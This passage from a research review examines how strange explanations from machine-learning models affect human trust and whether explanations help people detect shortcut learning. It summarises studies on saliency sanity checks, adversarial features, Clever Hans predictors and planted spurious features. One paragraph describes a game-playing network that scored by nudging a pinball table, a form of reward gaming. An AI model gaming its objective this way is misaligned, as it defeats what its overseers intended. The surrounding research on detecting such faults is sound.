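The applicants were applying for jobs as insurance and finance clerks. Six graduate students in organisational psychology had rated the applicants' CVs, which gave the researchers a "true" suitability of 50%, 60% or 70% for each applicant. The inaccurate scores were 40 percentage points lower. After each applicant, participants rated the applicant themselves and said whether the score was what they had expected and how much they trusted the algorithm.

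People rated the low scores as less expected and trusted the algorithm less. Their trust was 2.53 on a five-point scale with low scores and 2.97 with accurate scores. Once the researchers controlled for surprise, accuracy had no remaining effect on trust.

Behaviour followed a different pattern. Participants' own ratings were on average 15 points from the accurate scores and 27 points from the inaccurate ones. Surprise accounted for less than half of that gap. Hunsicker and colleagues suspect that part of the rest is anchoring, people's tendency to stay near a number they have just seen. A person can find a score of 20% absurd, trust the algorithm less because of it, and still give the applicant 47% when 60% would be right.

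Half of the participants also saw a bar chart explaining how five features, such as the final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the researchers shifted the bars downwards too. In one chart, an applicant's grade lowered her score heavily and her English lowered it further, although her CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected people to compare the chart with the CV, notice the contradiction and move further from the score.

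Instead, the charts kept people closer to the inaccurate scores (p = .003) without making those scores any more surprising. People with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better. But the effect on behaviour was small. Having a chart explained about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the inaccurate scores. The researchers also found this effect in an exploratory analysis, which they ran after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed.

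This supports only half of the idea that strange explanations lower trust by violating expectations. It suggests that surprising outputs lower trust, but even that needs some caution. The researchers measured surprise but did not control it, and they asked about it together with trust, so a participant who was annoyed with the algorithm might have marked it down on both questions. They had also registered a different model in advance, and moved surprise to the centre while writing the paper.

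The study could not show the other half, that surprising reasons lower trust. Hunsicker and colleagues varied the accuracy of the scores, and the charts were wrong only when the scores were wrong, so nobody saw a strange chart with an accurate score. The study does show that an explanation can contradict the facts on the same page without surprising people, in which case surprise can't lower their trust.

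### Expecting a model to reason like a person

A second mechanism concerns where the expectation comes from. Jacovi and Goldberg borrow from social science the idea that an explanation of behaviour consists of a chain of causes and a social attribution. In social attribution, the listener credits the actor with beliefs and goals, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People readily do this even when the actor has no goals. In a well-known 1944 experiment, viewers ascribed feelings and intentions to animated geometric shapes.

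On this account, people complete a model's explanation in the same way. Someone who notices that translation software keeps translating "doctor" with a masculine word may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men, though it has no system of beliefs. Someone who sees a highlighted passage in a product review may take it as a summary the model made before deciding, or as evidence it collected afterwards to support its decision. People use highlighters for both purposes. If the highlighted words look random, they don't work as a summary or as evidence, and the reader has no sensible intention to ascribe to the model.

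The model may be using the highlight in a way that no reader would think of. Jacovi and Goldberg checked for this in their two-part classifiers, where the position of the selected words can signal the label. For one that sorted film reviews, a separate model given only the highlighted positions, without the words, predicted the label correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carried information about the label, though this doesn't prove that the classifier used it.

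Social attribution resembles Papenmeier and colleagues' explanation of why even faithful highlights lowered trust in their most accurate classifier. But Jacovi and Goldberg offer an argument and some experiments on classifiers, with no study of users, so their claim that random-looking highlights lower trust is a prediction.

One way to test social attribution would be to see whether strange explanations bother people less if they know how much these models' reasoning differs from human reasoning. In the experiment with 3 × 3 images, familiarity with AI made no detectable difference to the effect. This is only weak evidence against social attribution, because the dots in that study showed a plainly wrong rule, which experts have as much reason as anyone to mind.

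The opposite test would be to make a model seem more human and see whether people mind strange reasons more. Chu and colleagues did only the first part. One of their groups received the same age predictions from "Pat", an AI with a name and a picture, described in the instructions as an imperfect teammate. Those participants guessed about as well as people who saw good highlights, but nobody saw Pat together with highlights on the wall.

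### Failing at something easy

The third mechanism is what people infer from a mistake. In two experiments, people looked for targets with the help of an automatic aid that was sometimes wrong. The researchers made the aid err only on difficult trials for some participants, and only on easy trials or on both kinds for others. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials too, and they did worse overall as a result. It made little difference whether the aid had missed a target or reported one that wasn't there.

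These people seem to have assumed that a system that fails at something obvious can't be good at something hard. That assumption works reasonably well for human colleagues but less well for machines, because what is hard for a machine may differ from what is hard for a person.

The same inference could apply to explanations. Anyone can find the cat in a photograph, so a highlight on the armrest looks like failure at an easy task, and the viewer may conclude that the model can't recognise cats. The students who saw meaningless boxes on photographs of cats and dogs did expect the system to make more mistakes. The age-guessing experiment fits this explanation much less well. Finding a face is easier than judging its age, so highlights that missed the face should have lowered trust sharply, yet people stayed almost as close to the model's predictions as before.

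People may not see an odd highlight as a failure in the way they see a wrong answer as one. In the target experiments, the aid gave answers that people could see were wrong. An estimate of someone's age can be good even when the highlight is on the wall, and a participant who thinks the estimate looks right may blame the highlight on a poor display. The target experiments can't settle this because they varied the aid's errors, not its reasons.

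### What differed between the studies

The experiments that compared strange highlights with none also differed in several other ways, any of which could account for the conflicting results.

| Task | Could people check the answer? | Did they judge the explanations along the way? | What did the researchers measure? | Effect of strange explanations, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 images (the larger study) | Yes, they knew the rule | Indirectly, by rating the learned rule after every ten images | Questionnaire | Lower trust |
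| Cats and dogs | Yes, at a glance | Yes, after each photograph | Estimates of accuracy | Lower estimates |
| Offensive tweets | By their own judgement | No | Questionnaire and changes of label | Lower trust, but equally so for faithful highlights with the most accurate classifier |
| Ages (Chu and colleagues) | Only roughly | No, only at the end | Distance from the prediction | No significant change |

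The simplest possibility is that strange explanations lower trust only when people notice they are strange. Nourani and colleagues made sure people would notice in the cats-and-dogs study by testing their boxes on other people first. In the age-guessing study, participants rated the random highlights only 0.66 points below the good ones on average, on a seven-point scale, so many either didn't see the problem or didn't mind it. Highlights on individual pixels are also hard to read, even when they are good. If people could barely tell good highlights from bad ones, the bad ones were unlikely to lower trust. A proper test would draw only some participants' attention to the oddity, which none of these experiments did.

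Asking people to rate each explanation can draw their attention to it. Nourani and colleagues did this after every photograph, mainly to keep people attentive, and it may have given the boxes more influence than in ordinary use. Chu and colleagues told participants to consider the highlights but didn't ask for a rating until the end, and the instruction alone evidently didn't produce a large effect. It is still unclear whether the rating makes the difference, because neither team ran the same task with and without it, though that would be easy to do.

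People also differ in whether they know the answer themselves. This difference is central to how Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) try to reconcile the research in *Explaining the Unexplainable*. They argue that people who can easily check an output judge the system by its performance, and an explanation can do little except expose errors. People who can't check it look for other signs of quality, such as an explanation.

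Sadeghi and colleagues class the age-guessing task as easy to check. But people working alone missed the true age by ten years on average, so they could not have checked most of the predictions. They could check whether the highlights were on the face. If the task counts as hard to check, then across the studies in the table, strange explanations lowered ratings where people could judge the answers themselves and had no significant effect where they couldn't. People who know what makes an animal a cat also know what a good reason for saying "cat" would look like, but they may be less sure which parts of a photograph should matter when they can't tell a 41-year-old from a 49-year-old.

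Sadeghi and colleagues tested only hard tasks. They asked 162 people to predict strokes, rainfall or the safety of drinking water from a list of measurements, then showed them the answer from a "smart" labelling system and let them change their predictions. The system actually picked answers at random, and the researchers chose cases so that exactly half of its answers were correct. One group also saw written explanations, for instance that 86% of people with similar values were at low risk of a stroke. The figures came from real records but had nothing to do with how the system chose its answer.

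People who saw explanations had about twice the odds of switching to the system's answer when it disagreed with them (odds ratio 2.18, 95% interval 1.04 to 4.56), and they reported more trust in the system. The theory predicts this for hard tasks, but it also implies that explanations should matter most to people who are unsure. In the statistical model, explanations raised the chance of switching from 71% to 87% among the least confident people and from 10% to 14% among the most confident, but the difference in effect was not significant. This study is the closest to a direct test of whether knowing the answer matters, and the expected pattern didn't appear. Its explanations were also designed to persuade, so it provides little evidence about strange ones.

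What people stand to lose could matter too. Langer and colleagues varied this by asking for either a small favour or a large one that took more time, and the empty reason helped only with the small one. But their experiment had no computer in it, and the difference between the two favours is too uncertain to rely on. Chu and colleagues doubled the pay of the best guessers, which gave their participants more reason to think than most volunteers have. Everyone in the study had the same incentive, however, so it can't show whether having money at stake makes people concentrate on the answer and ignore the explanation. Eiband and colleagues chose a low-risk app on purpose and suggest repeating their study with medical decisions.

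The last condition, whether researchers measured attitude or behaviour, is the only one tested directly, because several studies measured both in the same people. Attitude and behaviour changed together for users of the nutrition app and for people predicting strokes and rainfall. In the study on job applicants, explanations changed how closely people followed the inaccurate scores but not how much they trusted the algorithm. Among these experiments, only the one on tweets measured both and varied how strange the explanations were. With the 76% accurate classifier, random highlights lowered reported trust but hardly changed how often people switched to its wrong labels. Chu and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their participants could have thought less of the model when its explanation highlighted the wall and still entered an age close to its prediction.

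## Is it justified to distrust a correct answer given for a strange reason?

People who mark a model down for its odd reasons may be right to do so, even if every answer they have seen was correct. The argument for their distrust is about answers the model has not given yet, and it has three premises:

1. An unreasonable explanation makes it more likely that the model relies on a shortcut.
2. A model that relies on a shortcut does badly once the shortcut stops predicting the label.
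3. The people who use the model will meet conditions in which the shortcut stops predicting the label.

Anyone who accepts all three should expect the model to do worse in future than its record suggests.

Shortcuts fail when conditions change, almost by definition. Whether conditions will change depends on the user. A clerk who only files photographs from one park, where every dog wears a lead, can ignore the problem, but most users can't be sure their conditions will stay the same. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust in a model's record as trust in the evaluation that produced it. That trust is justified only if the evaluation's labels were right, its cases resemble the ones the user will meet, the world does not change much in the meantime, and the score measures what the user cares about. Test sets usually resemble later cases imperfectly.

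The step from a strange explanation to a shortcut is the most doubtful part of the argument.

### How much a strange reason should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work this out. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 10% of models like this one rely on a shortcut. A model with a shortcut gives an unreasonable explanation with probability 0.9. A sound model, meaning one without a shortcut, does so with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 such models:

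| | Unreasonable explanation | Reasonable explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

A user who sees an unreasonable explanation is dealing with one of the 270 models in the first column, and 90 of those rely on a shortcut. The chance of a shortcut has risen from 10% to one third:

P(shortcut | unreasonable) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

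Now suppose that both kinds of model are 95% accurate on data like the old data. On new data, sound models stay at 95% and shortcut models drop to 50%. Before seeing any explanation, the user should expect 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% accuracy on the new data. After an unreasonable explanation, the expected accuracy falls to 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 50% = 80%. A reasonable explanation would have raised it to about 94%.

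If a model was 95% accurate on old data, its expected accuracy on similar data is still 95%, even if its explanations look strange. Strange explanations can therefore justify trusting the model less in deployment, where the data may differ, without justifying less trust in its answers on the cases already seen. In the cats-and-dogs study, for example, the meaningless boxes gave students no good reason to expect more mistakes if the new photographs resembled the old ones.

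The same numbers show why another correct answer on familiar data should do little to restore trust. Both kinds of model are right 95% of the time on such data, so a correct answer leaves the chance of a shortcut at 33%. On new data, a shortcut model is right only half the time, so correct answers there are much stronger evidence against a shortcut. Five in a row would cut the chance of a shortcut from 33% to about 2%, if the five cases are independent.

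Repeated strange explanations are usually not independent. A poor explainer can put a strange highlight on every photograph even when the model is sound, and a second strange highlight then adds almost no evidence that the model uses a shortcut. If the explanations were independent, a second one would raise the chance of a shortcut to 69%.

The conclusion is sensitive to the 0.2 chance that a sound model gives an unreasonable explanation. If that chance were 0.8, an unreasonable explanation would raise the chance of a shortcut only from 10% to 11%, and the user should hardly react.

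### Telling the sources of strangeness apart

The explanation for a sound model's answer can be strange because the model uses a valid signal that people don't know about, or because the explanation method misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Tests can distinguish both cases from a model that relies on a shortcut.

| Source of the strangeness | Randomise the model's weights: does the explanation change? | Remove or alter the highlighted feature: does the output change? | Test on data from elsewhere: does accuracy hold? |
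|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Valid but unfamiliar signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unfaithful explainer | Often not | Often not | Depends on the model |

These results are typical, but each test has a weakness. Covering the lead with a grey patch may change the output only because the training photographs contained nothing like the patch. Accuracy on photographs from elsewhere can fall because they are blurred or badly lit. The cleanest test changes only the suspect feature. For the cat-or-dog model, that would mean using the same camera to photograph dogs without leads and cats with leads.

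### Valid signals that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image classifiers rely on many signals that people cannot see. It starts from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier output the wrong label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made small changes to the image. Useful but non-robust features look like noise to people. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours a faint pattern of pixels as readily as an ear or a tail.

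To show that such patterns really predict labels, the researchers built a training set in which every image looks mislabelled. For example, they altered the pixels of a dog photograph very slightly until an ordinary classifier output "cat", then added it to the set as a cat, although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

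| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship". A classifier that learned from the visible animals would get ordinary photographs wrong nearly every time. The classifier trained on these labels got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs right, when guessing would get 10%, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible patterns.

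If a model relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation of it will look strange, and an explanation that looks sensible must leave something out. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect explanations of these models to be both faithful and meaningful to people. To get both, developers would have to change the training to build in human assumptions about which features should count.

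This weakens the inference from a strange reason to a shortcut, but doesn't remove it. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the experiment can't separate a real property of cats from a quirk in how someone collected pictures of cats. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes some non-robust features that are tied to meaningful patterns in the image and others that are artefacts of the dataset, and so are effectively shortcuts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features and instead exploit blind spots of one particular model.

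Users may not want a model to rely on a signal even when it is valid. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, asks whether people who could recognise non-robust features would use them to classify things. A clerk sorting pet photographs might as well use them, but someone filtering images that others are trying to sneak past the filter should not, because an adversary can reverse a non-robust feature with changes that nobody would notice.

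### Learning AlphaZero's reasons

In chess, experts have studied a machine's strange reasons and partly come to share them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network nevertheless encodes many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

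In each position, AlphaZero explores possible sequences of moves and prefers one. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the preferred sequence with its activity along worse ones, and treated each simple pattern that was consistently stronger along the preferred sequence as a candidate concept. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if this version got better at choosing the full program's moves in other positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

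Four leading grandmasters took part. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

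| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(For the last player, the 2025 paper prints 7 of 15, but the percentages in both versions only fit 16.)

The AlphaZero plans went against what the players had learned to look for. In one example, most strong players would use a rook to attack the exposed black king, but AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure and gives Black time, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. One grandmaster called a pawn advance in another puzzle "not natural".

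The study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because that mix of gains, ties and losses implies at least 0.3. There was no comparison group, so scores may have risen because the new puzzles were easier or because the players learned to look for odd moves in general. "Correct" meant "what AlphaZero played", so the study shows that people can learn the concepts, but the evidence that the concepts are good comes from AlphaZero's strength as a player.

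Still, some of the world's best chess players found good plans strange, and they got better at finding such plans after a little study. For a system that outperforms experts, the chance that a sound model looks strange may be far higher than 0.2, in which case a strange reason is weak evidence of a fault. A track record is also easier to trust in chess, because the rules are the same at every tournament. If a hospital buys diagnostic software from another country, its patients may differ from those the software was tested on.

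### Explainers that ignore the model

An explanation can also look strange, or reassuring, for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced the learned weights of an object recognition network with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. They recomputed the highlights after each of the 17 steps. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a method that describes the network should produce very different highlights.

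The plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output, passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, which also computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because it gave almost the same picture for the trained network as for the random one. Two other methods, including the widely used integrated gradients, had mixed results. Randomising just the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the label and which against it, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible for much longer because both methods multiply the gradient by the image itself.

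In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and trained networks on them. Such a network can memorise its training images, but on new ones it does no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognised it. They point out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model, produces similar pictures.

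In these examples, the failing method made a useless network look sensible. Guided Backpropagation also tends to produce more attractive pictures than the plain gradient, so a user who judged by appearance would choose the method that failed. In terms of the Bayesian example, a method that produces the same picture whatever the model has learned gives strange explanations equally often for shortcut models and sound ones, so its pictures should not change the user's estimate.

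Later work has qualified the verdict on particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that in an image of a digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A method may therefore highlight it for both a trained and a random network, and the two maps will match even if the method is good. So they made images with more than one object. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

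Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model. They object that the test depends on the choice of images and is easy to pass with suitable ones. Their evidence on the paired photographs consists of example pictures from a network with about 77% accuracy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result, since every method it examined that leaves the gradient unmodified responded to randomisation.

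Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the highlights from a new kind of image classifier. Passing the test shows that the highlights depend on the model, but not that they describe it correctly. Developers can run it once, before any user has to wonder about a strange highlight like the one on the armrest.

Strange highlights in text can be harder to diagnose. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signals in punctuation as well as position in their two-part classifiers, where the label depends only on the highlighted words. They counted the commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features in the selected text and tried to predict the classifier's decision from the counts. This worked 58% of the time for one classifier of film reviews, compared with 51% using the same counts from the whole review. The difference is small and doesn't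 prove that the classifier used punctuation as a code.

### Should people judge models by whether their reasons are plausible?

The case for plausibility is that it can warn people before anything goes wrong. If nobody has data from the new conditions, a model's reasons are among the few things people can check in advance. Jacovi and colleagues use the term "intrinsic" for trust that comes from a model's reasons. This trust can rest on basic beliefs, such as that the number of commas in a text should not affect the decision. They accept that this only works for people who have relevant beliefs. A lay user can follow every step of a simple medical model without knowing whether the steps are good.

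One objection is that people's beliefs may be wrong, as the grandmasters' partly were. This objection applies more when a person just doesn't see why a feature would matter than when they know it is irrelevant. Everyone knows that a lead doesn't make an animal a dog, so a faithful highlight on the lead is strong evidence of a shortcut. A highlight on a patch of fur, or an odd queen move, is only puzzling, which makes it much weaker evidence.

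Jacovi and Goldberg instead object that plausibility serves the wrong purpose. Users want to understand how the model reached its decision, but a plausible explanation persuades them that the decision is right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that learns to highlight the same words as people. It labels a review of a film about the history of Iran negative, although the reviewer liked the film and was disappointed only that it was so short. The word "Iran" caused the error, but the model highlights "disappointed" because people avoid giving reasons like "Iran". A reader would therefore mistake prejudice for an innocent error. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg consider the pursuit of plausible explanations an ethical issue.

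This is a good objection to training explanations to be plausible, but not to users judging a model by its reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg would leave it to the user to decide whether the model's steps are plausible. Training for plausibility does interfere with that judgment, though. In the Bayesian example, an explanation is informative because shortcut models give unreasonable ones much more often than sound models do, with a probability of 0.9 compared with 0.2. If developers train for plausibility and the 0.9 falls to 0.3, an unreasonable explanation raises the chance of a shortcut only to 14%. Worse, 70 of the 100 shortcut models now give a reasonable explanation, up from 10, so a reasonable explanation is much less reassuring.

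Even when distrust is justified, rejecting the model may be a mistake. Suppose the user in the example could do the task alone with 85% accuracy. After an unreasonable explanation, she should expect the model to be 80% accurate on new data, so she would do better without it. But if she could find out whether the model was sound, she could use it when it was and work alone when it wasn't, for an expected accuracy of 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 85%, or about 92%. An unreasonable explanation is therefore a better reason to test a model than to discard it, provided that people can test it well.

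## Can people find a faulty model by reading its explanations?

If an unreasonable explanation is a good reason to test a model, people who read explanations should be better at finding faults. They were better in the best-known experiment on this question, but the researchers had chosen a fault that was easy to see. The results are weaker when the fault is subtle, or when readers don't know there may be one.

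### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on the output of an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

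The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME highlights and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named the snow or background.

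| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

This is a large change, but the conditions made the fault easy to spot. Snow takes up a lot of the picture and is obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. Both of the model's mistakes were also clues that it relied on snow, and 12 students had thought of snow before they saw any highlights. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without highlights, so some of the other students might have noticed the snow anyway.

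The same paper describes a test in which people who were not machine learning experts compared two versions of the classifier for newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. The original version scored 94.0% on those messages but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. The second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words from the data, scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. Someone who looked only at the newsgroup scores would wrongly choose the original. People who saw the two versions' explanations side by side were good at choosing the second version, and they did better still when the explained messages were a varied set picked by an algorithm instead of a random set.

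### Sorting explanations by the thousand

With a real model, someone has to find the revealing cases among thousands of ordinary ones. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault that nobody had planted. The fault came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One classifier recognised horses well, but for some pictures the explanation highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this kind of text. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

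To look for such faults in a whole dataset, the researchers developed a procedure that sorts explanations into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of interest, for example every horse. The method they used, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the model's score for the label and passes it back through the network. Each neuron divides the amount it holds among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron holds 6 units and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The values that reach the pixels add up to the original score.
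2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them quicker to compare.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering. This method links each heatmap to the ones most like it, then looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Check how distinct the groups are. The clustering produces an ordered list of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large gap between two neighbouring values indicates well-separated groups.
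5. Show the groups to a person, who judges whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognise the object.

For horses, the procedure found four groups of heatmaps. One group marked the horse and rider, two marked the source tag (one in upright pictures, the other in wide ones), and the last marked hurdles and other signs of horse riding. A person still has to decide whether a hurdle is an acceptable reason for the label "horse".

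The procedure also found a shortcut that people had missed. The researchers had trained a neural network on photographs from the same collection, and for horses its highlights correctly covered the horse and rider. They had inspected the highlights for all 20 kinds of object by hand and noticed nothing wrong with aeroplanes. Using the groups, they found that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the edges of the picture. The network needed square pictures, so the software filled in the borders, mostly with plain blue around aeroplanes. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

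Whether a strange group is a fault can depend on where people will use the model. When one network played a pinball video game, none of the highlights fell on the flippers. The network had learned to score by nudging the table so the ball kept rolling over the same switch. This works in the game, but a real machine would end the turn after a few hard shoves.

Researchers have since automated more of the search. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both an image and a text. Its method measures how much each prediction depends on each input and flags predictions with an unusual balance. In a test with planted shortcuts, it flagged every case with a shortcut in the image and 73.8% of those with one in the text, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text cases, but also flagged 4.4% of the sound cases in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. These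 figures come from small pools of 10 or 15 inputs per group. The method compares each prediction with the model's usual behaviour, so it may miss a shortcut that the model uses most of the time.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for patterns that recur in explanations of a classifier's decisions about sound recordings. During training, the researchers paired five kinds of sound with a misleading second sound, such as birds with wind. In four of the pairs, the second sound helped the classifier recognise the first, which suggests that the classifier had learned the shortcut. It had not learned the shortcut for the fifth pair, dogs and clocks. Researchers who plant a shortcut therefore need to check that the model uses it, or they may blame an explanation for failing to show a fault the model doesn't have.

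*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found shortcuts that nobody had planted in models that predict the outcome of UK employment tribunal cases from text. The best of its simpler models gives each three-word phrase a weight, so the weights can serve as a faithful explanation. Few people would carefully read 5,000 phrases and their weights, but an audit of that many, which relied on a language model, found 200 phrases that tended to reveal the outcome, including "sought to amend" and "respondents failed to".

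### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked separately whether explanations show a fault and whether people act on it. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was against the sky and every dog was in a bamboo forest. The network was then 97% accurate at sorting pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them. Highlights from the 15 explanation methods they tested reflected the background.

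In the user study, 54 people played quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and highlights, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three highlighting methods.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad (an averaged gradient) | Integrated gradients |
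|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, people "fail to identify defective models using attributions" (highlights). That seems too strong for the second row. With two of the three methods, the median fell from 4 to 2, and most people said the highlights were not where they had expected. But some still recommended the classifier, and with integrated gradients the median did not change.

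People rejected the classifier with wrong training labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. They did the same when the researchers reset a classifier's last layer to untrained values or showed it breeds it had never learned. Most people can recognise some dog breeds, so they could judge these predictions. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people may not be able to do this for tasks in which they have no expertise. A model that relies on a shortcut is also harder to detect this way, because its predictions on familiar data are usually right.

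A later paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), studies cases where nobody knows what to look for. Their example is an engineer who is given a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag. To test such cases, they planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knees and identifying dog breeds. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted feature to pictures of other classes switched the output to the class it was linked to in training more than 85% of the time.

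The faulty model's highlights marked the tag in pictures that contained it, but nothing in them pointed to the fault when the tag was missing. The researchers compared highlights from faulty and sound models on the same tagless hand X-rays, using a similarity score on which identical pictures get 1. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.75. Three other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, within the 0.2 to 0.4 range that the paper treats as weak similarity, so their highlights looked quite different for the two models. But the engineer has no sound model to compare with hers, unlike the people who chose between two newsgroup classifiers. Even if she noticed something odd in the highlights on a tagless hand, it wouldn't lead her to suspect tags.

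Highlights also raised false alarms, often falling on the tag even when a sound model ignored it. Across the tasks, the similarity between the highlights and a perfect outline of the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for faulty models and from 0.41 to 0.81 for sound ones. With the plain gradient on dog breeds, the sound model scored higher than the faulty one, at 0.76 against 0.71. *Feature salience* (2026) claims more generally that explanations follow features that stand out, whether or not they are informative for the task.

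The methods did worst on the blurred background, where the similarity to the correct highlight was between 0.13 and 0.35 even for faulty models. Real shortcuts can be at least as hard to show. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which a highlight can't mark.

Another method, TCAV, measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses and illustrates with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes and was less prone to false alarms than highlights. But the user first has to think to test for a tag. Scores for other concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not reveal the problem.

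The researchers then gave a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned only one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. People rated whether they would recommend the classifier, again on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table gives the median answers.

| What people saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
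|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlights (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
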